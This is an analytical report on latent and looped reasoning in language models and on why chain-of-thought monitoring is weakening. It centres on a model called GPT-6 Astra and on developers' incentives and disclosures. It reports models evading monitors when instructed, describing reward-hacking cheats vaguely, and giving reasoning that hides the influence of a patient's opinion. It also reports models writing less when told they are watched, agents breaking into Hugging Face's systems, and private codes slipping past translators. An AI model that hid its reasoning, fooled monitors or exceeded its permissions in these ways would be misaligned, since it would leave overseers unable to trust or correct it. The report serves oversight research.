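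The looped model did worse than OLMo-2, an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters, which scored 61.9% on the same mathematics test. OLMo-2 had trained on five times as many tokens, but the looped model used about as much computation per token as an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters. Multiplying parameters in billions by tokens in trillions gives 28 for OLMo-2 (7 × 4) and about 26 for the looped model (32 × 0.8), so the two training runs used roughly the same amount of computation. Much of the gap may come from OLMo-2's better training data, since Geiping and colleagues had the budget for only one large run and had not tested their mix of data beforehand.

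### Comparisons at equal computation

By 2026, researchers were making fairer comparisons. *SMELT* (2026), from a team at Tsinghua University, ByteDance and elsewhere, notes that a 12-layer model looped twice stores half as many layers as a 24-layer model but takes about as much computation to run. Most earlier studies didn't account for the looped model's extra computation.

Schwethelm and colleagues found that looped models did worse than ordinary ones when both used the same amount of computation. *SMELT* reports their result as showing that running a block *r* times is worth about *r*^0.46 separate blocks. Four passes through one block therefore use as much computation as four separate blocks but are worth about 1.9. The looped models also had fewer parameters, which could explain why they did worse.

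The SMELT team avoided this problem by using mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. They repeated the middle half of the layers once, made the layers narrower to offset the extra computation, and added experts to restore the number of parameters. They kept the memory needed to run the model almost the same. In models with up to 54 billion parameters, the looped models predicted text as accurately as unlooped ones with 6.8 to 18.0% less training computation. Two passes worked better than three or four.

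This is the best evidence that a ban on looping would make models less efficient, and it suggests the loss would be moderate. Without looping, a developer would need about 7 to 22% more computation to reach the same result. The estimate comes from training on at most 215 billion tokens, and nobody has shown that it holds for frontier models.

Feeding internal states forward from one token to the next has produced larger savings, though under narrower conditions. Wang and colleagues trained models with 1 billion parameters that take both the chosen token and the last internal state as input. These models matched or nearly matched ordinary models trained on about 1.5 times as many tokens, and used less than 1% more computation per generated token.

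Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) asked in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* whether a developer could use the extra training computation better. In their version, each training token took 1.20 to 1.27 times as much computation as in an ordinary model. At a fixed model size and with plenty of text, feedback still saved up to 48% of the training computation, because the ordinary model had to go over the same text many more times to catch up. With little text per parameter, feedback added 8% more computation than it saved.

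But by their fitted formula, a plain transformer about 1.2 times larger, trained with the same computation on the same text, predicted text slightly better than the model with feedback in every case. The larger model costs more to run, so feedback can still save money for a company with many users. A developer who only wants the most capable model for a given training budget would gain nothing from feedback, at least at the sizes they tested, up to 778 million parameters.

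These studies mostly measure how well a model predicts text. Fan and colleagues tested whether latent reasoning can replace a written chain of thought. Earlier methods had matched written reasoning in models the size of GPT-2 but fell behind above 1 billion parameters, and the gap widened as models grew. Their method, LOTUS, puts a row of blank positions between the question and the answer and runs the whole model over them several times. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, LOTUS came within 1 point of written reasoning on grade-school mathematics and beat it on average on other mathematics tests.

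LOTUS also finished its reasoning 2.5 times as fast as a model that wrote short equations and 6.9 times as fast as one that wrote sentences. It didn't necessarily use less computation, because each pass works on every blank position. The number of blanks is fixed, so the model can't think for longer when a problem is hard.

None of these models beats a strong text-reasoning model on hard problems. LOTUS matches short written solutions to school exercises, not chains of thousands of tokens on competition mathematics. According to *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026), small looped networks have solved Sudoku, mazes and ARC-AGI puzzles, but those are highly structured tasks. GPT-6 Astra may be an exception because it reportedly uses recurrent depth, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed that, and Astra still writes a chain of thought.

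Looping and writing may also work best together. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) tests a looped coding model. Looping alone brought only single-digit gains on difficult tasks, but combining it with written reasoning improved results by more than the sum of the two separate gains. The researchers suggest that text breaks a problem into steps while the loops improve the work on each step. If they are right, a developer who allows some looping but keeps the written reasoning would get most of the benefit.

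### Why latent reasoning is hard to train

A transformer trains quickly on written text because the whole document already exists, so the network can process every position at once. In latent reasoning, the input at each position depends on the internal state at the previous position, so training exactly this way on a 4,000-token document would take 4,000 passes, one after another. Coconut needs seven passes for six continuous thoughts.

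Wang and colleagues reduce this to two or three passes. They run the model over the whole text as usual, shift every final state one position to the right, feed these states back in and run the model again. This only approximates how the model generates text, but it lets the model process all positions in parallel. In one training schedule, 75% of the batches used one pass, 22% used two and 3% used three, for an average of 1.28.

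A model trained with only one and two passes became unstable when the feedback continued for longer than in training. Using a third pass in 3% of training batches kept predictions steady through 30 rounds, though the researchers don't fully understand why.

Training a looped model can also fail. In Geiping and colleagues' first large run, the internal states for every token became nearly identical, and the model stopped improving. In the second, the model learned not to use the result of the previous loop, so 32 loops worked no better than one. The third run succeeded after the researchers changed how the network rescales its numbers and made it learn more slowly. Neither problem had appeared in small tests, so developers could run into new ones when they scale up further.

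Adding loops to a finished model doesn't reliably help either. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes this problem as especially pronounced in Ouro, a family of looped models from ByteDance. The makers of Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice, also tried more passes. They found only small gains, along with slower training and less stability, according to Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language model design.

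A harder problem is that people have written down a vast number of explanations and worked solutions, but nobody has examples of good latent reasoning. When trained without its stages of written reasoning, Coconut scored 14.4% in mathematics, no better than a model that answered immediately. LOTUS depends on text even more, because each blank position has to predict a particular token of a written solution.

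Geiping and colleagues hope that latent reasoning will capture kinds of thought that people find hard to put into words, such as spatial or physical intuition. So far, the methods that best replace a chain of thought are those that copy written steps most closely. Reinforcement learning might eventually take such models beyond their written examples, as it did for R1-Zero, but these experiments don't test that.

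### Counting the hidden steps

A developer who wants to keep reasoning in text needs to know how much hidden reasoning a new design would allow. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) proposed measuring this by opaque serial depth, the number of consecutive computing steps a model can take without passing through readable text. Steps done in parallel count as one. For example, adding eight numbers takes three steps, because a machine can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then the last two sums.

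For an ordinary transformer, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give this approximation, with each logarithm rounded up:

depth ≈ layers × (4 × log₂(width) + log₂(text length) + 17)

Width is how many numbers are in the internal vector. Geiping and colleagues' model has a width of 5,280 and trained on texts of 4,096 tokens, so each layer adds about (4 × 13) + 12 + 17 = 81 steps. The last row of this table adds invented feedback to show the effect:

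| Design | Calculation | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the eight layers once | 8 × 81 | 648 |
| The middle four layers 32 times | 132 × 81 | 10,692 |
| The same loops, with the last state also fed forward through 1,000 tokens | 1,000 × 10,692 | About 10.7 million |

With 32 loops, this small model is about as deep as Gemma 3 27B, an ordinary Google model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated that Gemma's depth is at most 11,662 steps, and Sheffield and colleagues found no open model with a written chain of thought that exceeds 17,000 steps. Looping can therefore keep a model within the current range of depths, and a 60-layer model run twice is no deeper than one with 120 separate layers. Feeding states forward is a much bigger change because the hidden path gets longer with every token.

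Wang and colleagues say their feedback adds essentially no depth when the model writes. This seems to contradict the table, but they are counting all consecutive steps, including those that pass through tokens. An ordinary model that writes 1,000 tokens also makes 1,000 passes in a row, but a reader can see what it carried from each pass to the next. Feedback also lets the model carry information between passes without writing it in the text.

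The measure depends heavily on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma drafts a block of text and revises it over many rounds instead of writing one token at a time. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts the model's depth at 28.6 times that of the matching Gemma model if its intermediate states count as unreadable, and 1.1 times if they count as readable.

Sheffield and colleagues settle such cases by counting tokens as readable if the model first learned them by imitating human material and nobody has since changed the network to use them as another kind of data. Developers can apply this rule before they train a model. But the rule also counts a garbled chain of thought as readable, so a low depth limits how much a model can do out of sight without guaranteeing that people can follow what the model writes.

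### Turning the numbers back into words

If people could translate latent reasoning reliably, developers could use these designs without losing oversight. Some early results are encouraging. When Hao and colleagues converted Coconut's first continuous thought in a mathematics problem into the nearest words, they often got intermediate results from the calculation. Fan and colleagues did the same with LOTUS and recovered most of the written solution's steps, along with valid alternative steps that had not appeared in training.

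LOTUS was a favourable case because its training had pushed each position to represent a particular written token. A vector can hold much more than that token. If a translator summarises the 65,536-bit vector in 100 tokens, the summary can carry only about 1,700 bits. That may be enough to capture everything important, since much of the vector may be useless. But a reader can't tell from the summary alone whether it omits something that affected the answer.

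Another approach is to train a natural language autoencoder, which translates a model's internal numbers into text and then tries to rebuild the numbers from that text. The rebuilding step tests whether the translation has left much out. But it can also train the translator to encode extra information in its choice of words, because a private code could rebuild the numbers better than an honest description. Sheffield and colleagues therefore don't count such text as readable if training has strongly optimised it to encode the internal numbers. Otherwise, a latent model could pass its internal states through these translations and appear to reason in English.

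## Why did GPT-6 Astra become more capable and harder to monitor?

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) introduced GPT-6 Astra on September 3 as the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed, and said it was harder to monitor than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is partly because Astra is much better than earlier models at shaping its chain of thought on request, and can solve much harder problems without writing one.

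### Rules about how to think

CoT controllability is how often a model can change the form or content of its chain of thought when told to. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* describes CoT-Control, a test set for this that OpenAI and three universities released in March 2026. It has more than 13,000 tasks, each combining a problem from an existing benchmark with a rule about the reasoning, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding a word closely tied to the problem. The score is the share of chains that follow the rule. Low scores are reassuring because a model that can't keep one word out of its reasoning probably can't keep a plan to cheat out of it either.

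All 13 reasoning models that the researchers tested did badly at controlling their reasoning. OpenAI gives a range of 0.1% to 15.4% for the frontier models of the time. The top score in The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* is 36.1%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That model was about a year old, so OpenAI's range probably excludes it. The models understood the rules well enough to score between 37.8% and 69.3% when the rules applied to their final answers instead, according to The Decoder. When GPT-5.2 was told to avoid the word "XOR" in its reasoning, it wrote that it had just used the word and then used it four more times.

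Larger models had more control over their chains of thought, and longer chains were harder to control. Control also fell during reinforcement learning. The score of OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, dropped by more than 90% while it trained on mathematics. One possible reason is that training for correct answers never rewards a model for following instructions about its reasoning, so it gradually stops following them. OpenAI said it didn't know why scores were low or whether they would stay low, but the drop during training suggested that more reinforcement learning would keep chains of thought hard to control.

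### From 1.7% to 60.9%

Six months later, that no longer held for OpenAI's own models. For OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company ran the question-answering part of CoT-Control again and compared chains of similar length. Length matters because every extra sentence is another chance to break the rule. A model that gets each sentence right 99% of the time will follow the rule throughout about 60% of 50-sentence chains, but only 13% of 200-sentence chains. These are the results for chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens:

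| Model | Chains that followed the rule |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

The rise began before Astra, since Sol already scored more than nine times as high as GPT-5.5.

Two of OpenAI's examples show that "control" covers different skills. In one, the models had to solve a physics problem while reasoning in alternating uppercase and lowercase letters. GPT-5.5 reasoned normally and broke the rule, Sol switched to symbols but still broke it, and Astra wrote out its whole calculation in alternating letters. All three got the right answer. In the other, Astra had to identify the official known as the "masked man on the white horse" while thinking about something other than the question. It described sunlight crossing a wooden desk, then answered correctly.

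Astra had to work through the physics problem, and it did so in an awkward form. It could answer the other question from memory, so it could fill its chain of thought with anything. Some of the increase in models' control over their chains of thought may therefore be a side effect of needing them less.

In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Astra followed the rule in 93% of samples and Sol in 48%. Sol scored 16% in the other test, so the result depends heavily on the details of the test. AISI also found that control weakens considerably over longer reasoning.

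### Less evidence in the chain of thought

OpenAI also measured monitorability directly, using Sol as the monitor and the score that combines catching real cases with clearing innocent ones. On average, Astra's chains of thought scored lower than Sol's at most lengths, though the gap narrowed as the chains got longer. Sol may be better at monitoring reasoning in its own style, which would exaggerate the gap.

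Most of the difference came from Astra writing less. At a medium effort setting, its chains of thought were much shorter than Sol's and more often empty or nearly empty, so they left out evidence the monitor needed. When OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length, the gap largely closed in three tests, including one on coding tasks with no honest solution, but remained in two others. In one of those two, a set of health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave an argument that looked independent of that opinion. Writing more didn't fix this problem, which also appeared in the earlier hint tests.

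Astra's wording was also vaguer. In short chains on the coding tasks, it often described a cheat as ordinary restructuring of the code, while Sol more openly called it a way around the rules. OpenAI says this isn't necessarily evidence of deliberate concealment.

Monitors that saw only actions and answers did better on Astra than on Sol. Part of this is a real improvement, because Astra's answers to the health questions mentioned the patient's opinion more often. But part of it arose because Astra hid a violation less skilfully in a test where both models committed it. A monitor that saw everything still did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths.

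Astra succeeded more often than Sol when OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, but OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning that a task required it to write out.

People can still follow most of what Astra writes. AISI describes Astra's style as more compressed than that of Sol or GPT-5.5, with more unclear phrases, and expects that context would explain only some of them. It also has preliminary evidence that Astra's reasoning gets less legible late in long tasks.

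Reading the reasoning can even mislead a monitor. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports an AISI simulation in which a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had to flag records of GPT-6 Astra breaking the rules. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. The reasoning may have given it plausible excuses for the violations. AISI warns that models from one family may also share blind spots. This is weak evidence about monitoring in general because OpenAI published neither the number of records nor an explanation. In OpenAI's own tests, monitors usually did much better with the reasoning than with actions alone.

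The trend has continued since. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

### Half an hour of mathematics without notes

Astra can often write less because it needs fewer written steps to solve a problem. Researchers measure how well a model works without written steps using a no-CoT (no chain-of-thought) time horizon. They choose problems with known or estimated human completion times, make the model answer without writing any reasoning, and fit a curve to its success rate as those times increase. The horizon is the human completion time at which the curve crosses 50%. If a model solves 90% of problems that take people two minutes, half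 of those that take ten minutes and 10% of those that take an hour, its horizon is ten minutes.

AISI put Astra's horizon on competition mathematics at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. It warned that contamination may have inflated Astra's figure. If some of the problems were in Astra's training data, it could have recalled the answers instead of working them out.

An independent estimate came out close to AISI's. For *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, researchers tested Astra on 37 benchmarks that cover puzzles, coding, language and other subjects as well as mathematics. They think the horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a possible range of 8 minutes to 1 hour. The range is wide because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks. A near-perfect score means the horizon lies somewhere beyond those problems, but it doesn't reveal how far. The researchers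 therefore invented benchmarks of much longer problems and assumed Astra would fail all of them:

| Benchmarks used | Estimated horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 31 real ones with short answers | 2.5 hours | 13 minutes to no clear upper limit |
| The same 31, plus three invented ones at 4, 8 and 16 hours | 43 minutes | 10 minutes to 5.1 hours |
| The same 31, plus ten invented ones from 2 to 96 hours | 19 minutes | 8 minutes to 1 hour |
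| Only the real ones on which Astra's results varied | 9 minutes | Not reported |

A commenter questioned the assumption of total failure, since it changes the estimate so much. The researchers replied that Astra already does badly on some short puzzles without reasoning, so it would be surprising if the model could solve problems that take people days. The assumption mostly affects the upper end of the range, and the lower end stays at around 10 minutes.

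The same method gave GPT-5.5 a horizon of 3 minutes, but with a range from under a minute to about an hour. Scores on individual benchmarks make a clearer comparison:

| Task, without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the rule behind coloured grids (ARC-AGI-1) | 28% | 92% |
| A harder version of the same task (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% |
| Following a series of look-ups | 63% | 100% |
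| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |

In the look-up task, each entry points to the next, and Astra followed up to ten links without a mistake. It must either fit more consecutive steps into a single pass than GPT-5.5 does or combine them more efficiently. It can also use extra positions for parallel work, as some open models do with filler dots. Adding 500 counting tokens to each question raised its math score by about 12 points.

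A half-hour horizon doesn't mean that Astra can plot in secret for half an hour. Astra fails most of the sudoku puzzles in the test, including many that take a person a few minutes, but it answers some questions that would take an expert hours. It could be better or worse at hidden planning than its mathematics suggests.

### What OpenAI found in November

In September, OpenAI said Astra is harder to monitor because it is more intelligent. Tomek Korbak, then a researcher there, said the company believed that neither direct training pressure on the chain of thought nor architectural changes had caused the decline in monitorability.

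Two months later, the company published a study of the question, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026). It examined how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models each affected no-CoT capability and CoT controllability, which it used as proxies for monitorability.

Models got better at reasoning without a chain of thought, one of the two proxies, when their base model (the network that pretraining produces) predicted text better. Some architecture changes also helped. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase the other proxy, models' control over their chain of thought. From this, Pachocki and colleagues predict that chains of thought will become less useful for monitoring as developers build more intelligent systems.

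They call both proxies imperfect. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning, and a model that can alternate capital letters won't necessarily conceal a plan. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that models with more control were no better at evading monitors in some of the tests.

The study improves on the September explanation because it separates causes that "more intelligent" combines. But we can know that a factor can change a proxy without knowing how much of Astra's change it accounts for.

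### A better base model

Greater general ability plausibly explains the rise in no-CoT capability. A network that predicts text better has probably learned to do more in each forward pass, so it needs fewer written intermediate steps.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, tracks this ability in *Perplexity and Intelligence* using log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and recent models below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gives to the correct next token has risen from 37% to 40% and then to about 45% or more. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the measure hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved sharply from GPT-5.3 onwards. He adds that Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, worries that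 the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement.

This timing fits OpenAI's explanation, but the size of the jump is harder to account for. AISI's estimate rose almost ninefold from Sol to Astra. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers who made the independent estimate predicted that horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra seems to have reached 30 minutes in 2026. Perhaps the base model improved abruptly, contamination inflated the scores, or something besides general ability contributed.

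### Recurrent depth

The most disputed possible explanation is recurrent depth, which means running the same layers repeatedly. In September, the news site The Information reported that Astra uses this technique, and that it improves the model's performance but makes less of its thinking visible. Many safety researchers were alarmed, and some feared that Astra did much of its reasoning in its internal numbers. Pachocki replied within hours that the computation depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

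If he is right, Astra is very different from the prototypes that loop dozens of times or pass their internal state from one token to the next. Several critics softened their view after his reply. But doubling a network's depth can still have a large effect. It more than tripled the number of steps that He and colleagues' small networks could follow, though large general-purpose models may gain much less.

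Pachocki's comparison is also with GPT-4 rather than Sol, the model OpenAI compared Astra with, so it puts an upper limit on Astra's depth but doesn't show how much deeper Astra is than Sol. The November study lists some architectural changes among the things that improve reasoning without a chain of thought, so recurrent depth may well have contributed to Astra's horizon. To find out how much, OpenAI would have to train a similar model without recurrent depth.

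Recurrent depth is a weaker explanation for control, which rose steeply between GPT-5.5 and Sol. Unless Sol also uses recurrent depth, something else must have caused that rise.

### Changes in training

Training better explains the increase in control. Korbak reported that control rose during Astra's reinforcement learning, unlike in earlier models. This is the opposite of the March result, but the training was different. OLMo-3-7B practised only mathematics, while OpenAI's models also practise working with people, tools and other AI systems. Pachocki has written that their reasoning increasingly blends with this communication. Developers have to supervise much of the communication, so the text they reward is harder to separate from the text they leave alone. A model that learns to follow instructions carefully in its messages may then do the same in its reasoning.

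Model-generated data could have a similar effect. When a developer trains a new model on an earlier model's output, the new model learns to imitate any reasoning in that output as it would other text. It might learn to control the style of its own chain of thought, as it can with other kinds of writing.

Korbak also found that control and no-CoT capability are strongly correlated across a few generations of models. This is weak evidence of a common cause, because any two abilities that rise with each release will be correlated.

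Pressure to save computation may explain some of Astra's short chains. Inc. Russia gives this as one reason for the loss of transparency, and Anwar and colleagues found earlier that a penalty on length made a model's reasoning harder to monitor. But a model that needs fewer steps would write shorter chains even without a penalty.

Another possible reason is that models have learned from their training data to expect monitoring, since that data may now include many papers and news stories about companies that read chains of thought. In one test where Astra was carrying out a forbidden action, it wrote much less when OpenAI mentioned that a monitor would see its reasoning, and the monitor caught fewer cases. In another test, the same kind of notice made no difference. Neither result shows that Astra learned to react this way from its training text. Anwar and colleagues studied a model whose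 reasoning became less monitorable after training on synthetic documents, so training text can have this kind of effect. Nobody appears to have published a test of this explanation on Astra.

A better base model probably explains much of what Astra can do without a chain of thought, but how much recurrent depth contributes is unknown. Changes in training are the most likely cause of its control over what it writes.

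### Does this show that readable reasoning costs capability?

As OpenAI made its models better, their chains of thought revealed less, so Astra is evidence that greater capability can make models harder to monitor. It is much weaker evidence that requiring readable reasoning makes a model less capable. Testing that would mean comparing Astra's performance with and without such a requirement, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have published that comparison.

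A model can become harder to monitor as it becomes more capable, even if making it show more of its work would not reduce its accuracy. In an invented example, Sol needs 1,000 tokens to solve a problem and Astra needs only 200. Astra is harder to monitor because a monitor can see less of its work. If a rule made Astra write out all 1,000 tokens, it would use more computation and time, but its answer could be just as good.

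OpenAI's results partly support this, since much of the gap in monitorability closed when Astra wrote longer chains. But making Astra write more may not be enough. When OpenAI asked it to make its reasoning more monitorable on coding tasks, the monitor caught no more of its cheating than before. A model can also fill the extra space with text unrelated to its answer, as Astra did with the sunlit desk.

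The capability or efficiency lost by restoring monitorability would depend on what reduced it. If recurrent depth is responsible, a developer could remove the loops. Judging by the much smaller models in *SMELT*, the loss of efficiency would be moderate. If reinforcement learning or model-generated data is responsible, changing it might reduce capability only slightly, though nobody has measured this on a frontier model. Anwar and colleagues improved monitorability with extra training in all three test models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor.

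Monitoring is hardest to preserve when the added capability comes from a better base model. A developer can make the model write out more of its reasoning, but it will still be able to solve the same problems without doing so. A rule about how the chain of thought reads would not remove that ability, and the only sure way to remove it would be to build a less capable model.

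## Will developers pay to keep reasoning readable?

A developer that gives up readable reasoning keeps all of the speed or accuracy it gains, but its competitors and the public share the risk from weaker oversight. Developers may therefore abandon readable reasoning for a small gain, even if they would all be better off keeping it.

In an invented example with two developers, a developer that drops readable reasoning gains 3 units of profit but creates a risk equivalent to 10 units of harm. Each developer bears 2 units of that harm, perhaps through lost trust in AI, and the public bears the other 6.

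| | Developer A | Developer B | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep readable reasoning | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A drops it | 3 − 2 = 1 | −2 | −6 |
| Both drop it | 3 − 4 = −1 | 3 − 4 = −1 | −12 |

A does better by dropping readable reasoning whatever B does. It gets 1 instead of 0 if B keeps it, and −1 instead of −2 if B drops it. B faces the same choice, so both drop it and each gets −1, when each would have got 0 if both had kept it. Dropping it benefits a developer whenever the gain exceeds the 2 units of harm that the developer bears itself, even if the gain is smaller than the total harm of 10.

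Mint's *Caution*, an opinion column, claims that OpenAI started such a race when it released Astra. Davies and Bearman describe a milder problem. They think most frontier developers value monitorability, but that each may hesitate to make sacrifices for it without assurance that its competitors will too. Assurance would be enough if developers had their own reasons to want readable reasoning and mainly feared falling behind, but not in the example, where A gains by breaking its promise even if B keeps its own.

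### What developers have promised

The best-known attempt at a shared position is the July 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues. Its 41 authors included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, all writing for themselves and not for their employers. They asked developers to do three things:

- develop good tests of monitorability
- publish the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models
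- take the results into account when deciding whether to train or release a model

The paper set no minimum level of monitorability. It said a developer might reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability if supervising a model's reasoning made the model behave much better, and it warned that firm commitments to preserve chains of thought in their current form could hinder better safety methods.

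OpenAI comes closer to a commitment in its system card for Astra, where it says it will not accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. OpenAI doesn't appear to have said what the limit is, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a model has crossed it. It has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, although Zvi noted a further decline in some tests.

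OpenAI sometimes accepts delays for safety. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes holding back GPT-6.1 Astra to meet the company's safety standards, and says the company tests monitorability during training and before release. OpenAI also has a direct interest in the test results, since Pachocki and colleagues call monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases, the arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use.

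After Astra's release, several OpenAI employees publicly called for a commitment across companies. Jasmine Wang wanted a shared standard against neuralese, and Korbak hoped frontier developers would agree never to train a large recurrent model that people can't monitor. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired Wang, Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had led the 2025 paper. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, Balesni said the three had been pushing inside the company for industry-wide commitments. A commentator quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* described them as central to that effort.

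KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information, while they called the company's stated reasons for firing them a pretext. OpenAI denies that it fired them for raising safety concerns.

In an open letter, the three researchers argued that companies that rely on monitorability for safety should not go ahead with developments that reduce it further. This is much stricter than the 2025 paper, which asked developers only to weigh such losses. In reply, OpenAI agreed that preserving monitorability "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI", according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company did not say what the commitment should contain or when it would make one.

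Other developers report similar problems. Davies and Bearman say that Anthropic has raised concerns about monitoring its most powerful models. Google DeepMind has said that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than the company's past models, though its chain of thought is still legible and informative. Neither company appears to have published a minimum level of monitorability that its models must meet.

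### Could readable reasoning pay for itself?

Developers would have little reason to drop readable reasoning if it made their products more useful. In early 2025, a programmer struggled to get o3-mini, an OpenAI model with hidden reasoning, to do a seemingly easy part of a task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed its chain of thought, so the programmer quickly saw that it could do this part only when it had room to write out every step. Judging by its token count, o3-mini had probably been writing too little. The programmer switched to Claude because its mistakes were easier to diagnose, not because it seemed more intelligent.

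This advantage can outweigh a lower test score. Of the two invented models from the start of this report, the first has no rule about plain English and solves 80% of problems, while the second has such a rule and solves 76%. Suppose a user tries once to correct each wrong answer. If the user can't see the first model's reasoning and fixes a tenth of its mistakes, the total rises to 82%. If the user can follow the second model's reasoning and fixes a third of its mistakes, the total rises to 84%, though reading the reasoning takes time.

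Developers also benefit from readable reasoning. Korbak and colleagues point out that it can reveal that a good test score came from memorised answers, or a bad one from a software bug. It can also help explain what happened in an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Much of what people know about the attack comes from the agents' chains of thought, according to Understanding AI. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI thinks its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the activity if it had been running.

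Customers get the benefit only if they can see the reasoning, and developers have reasons to hide it. Competitors could use the text to train their own models. Korbak and colleagues also feared that showing the reasoning to users would put developers under pressure to train it to look safe, so they made no recommendation about whether to show it. Letting customers see the reasoning may therefore make it less reliable evidence for a monitor.

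The second model's advantage also depends on users being able to improve on its reasoning. If they can fix only a tenth of its mistakes, the same share as for the first model, its total is 78.4% and the first model is ahead again at 82%. As models come to reason better than the people using them, users will be able to find and fix fewer mistakes.

Some people hope that developers will keep reasoning readable out of habit, even after human corrections stop helping. If the best models are readable until then, developers may keep building them that way, because nobody will know exactly when that point has passed. People would then be able to monitor at least one model that reasons much better than they do. The decline in Astra's monitorability makes this less likely. OpenAI says much of the decline came with greater intelligence, so monitorability can fall even if no developer decides to give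 it up.

### Is a loop just more layers?

OpenAI's Astra reportedly uses recurrent depth, which means running the same layers more than once. Researchers disagree about how much readability OpenAI has already given up by doing this. According to Understanding AI, a model that runs 100 layers twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200 separate layers, but it needs less memory and so costs less to run.

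Both designs allow about the same number of hidden steps, and developers have added layers for years without anyone calling it neuralese. Some researchers therefore thought critics had read too much into the news about Astra. One compared limited looping to stacking more layers, and said that something like a hundred passes before each token would be worrying. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, wasn't very worried about a model with twice as many effective layers as GPT-4, but he was much more worried that developers would keep adding loops.

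Whether developers keep reasoning readable will depend partly on how much each extra loop helps. Separate layers take up memory, which discourages developers from adding too many. Looping partly removes that limit because it reuses the same layers. But in *SMELT*, two passes worked better than three or four, so developers may have little reason to add more passes in similar designs. Methods that carry a model's internal state from one token to the next are a greater threat to readability, because they can save more computation and hide far more reasoning.

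False beliefs could also start a race to abandon readable reasoning. Pachocki said he wanted to prevent one "kicked off by confused reporting". If competitors wrongly believe that OpenAI has abandoned readable reasoning, they may decide they must drop it too to stay competitive. OpenAI can deny the reports, but outsiders can't check the denial without details of the model's design.

### Letting outsiders see the decline

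Davies and Bearman propose that developers regularly publish information about five conditions that chain-of-thought monitoring needs. They chose one indicator for each condition from 21 candidates, looking for measures that were informative and practical to report.

| Condition | What could break it | What developers would disclose |
|---|---|---|
| The model needs a chain of thought for complex reasoning | Latent reasoning | Access to the full text and details of the architecture for qualified outsiders |
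| People can read it | Drift away from human language | A legibility score on a standard scale |
| It reflects the model's actual reasoning | Justifications invented afterwards, or hidden codes | Scores on a range of faithfulness tests |
| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | A weak monitor, or one that colludes with the model | The share of harmful behaviour that escapes the monitor |
| It adds to what actions alone reveal | Reasoning too sparse to help | How much better a monitor does with the chain of thought than without it |

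The last indicator matters most for deciding whether readable reasoning is worth the lost capability. If a monitor that sees only actions does as well as one that also reads the reasoning, the developer gains little safety from keeping the reasoning readable. The first indicator, opaque serial depth, matters most for trust between competitors, because an outsider with details of the architecture could calculate it. Developers could agree on a maximum depth, though this would not stop a model from writing shorter or vaguer chains of thought.

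Davies and Bearman checked what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind currently publish. None of the three reports all five indicators, but at least one company has reported each indicator. The researchers leave the choice of tests open so that developers can adopt better ones and have less chance to game a fixed set, but this means two companies' scores may not be comparable. Davies and Bearman recommend that evaluators inside the companies, or an independent verification organisation, repeat the audit with deeper access.

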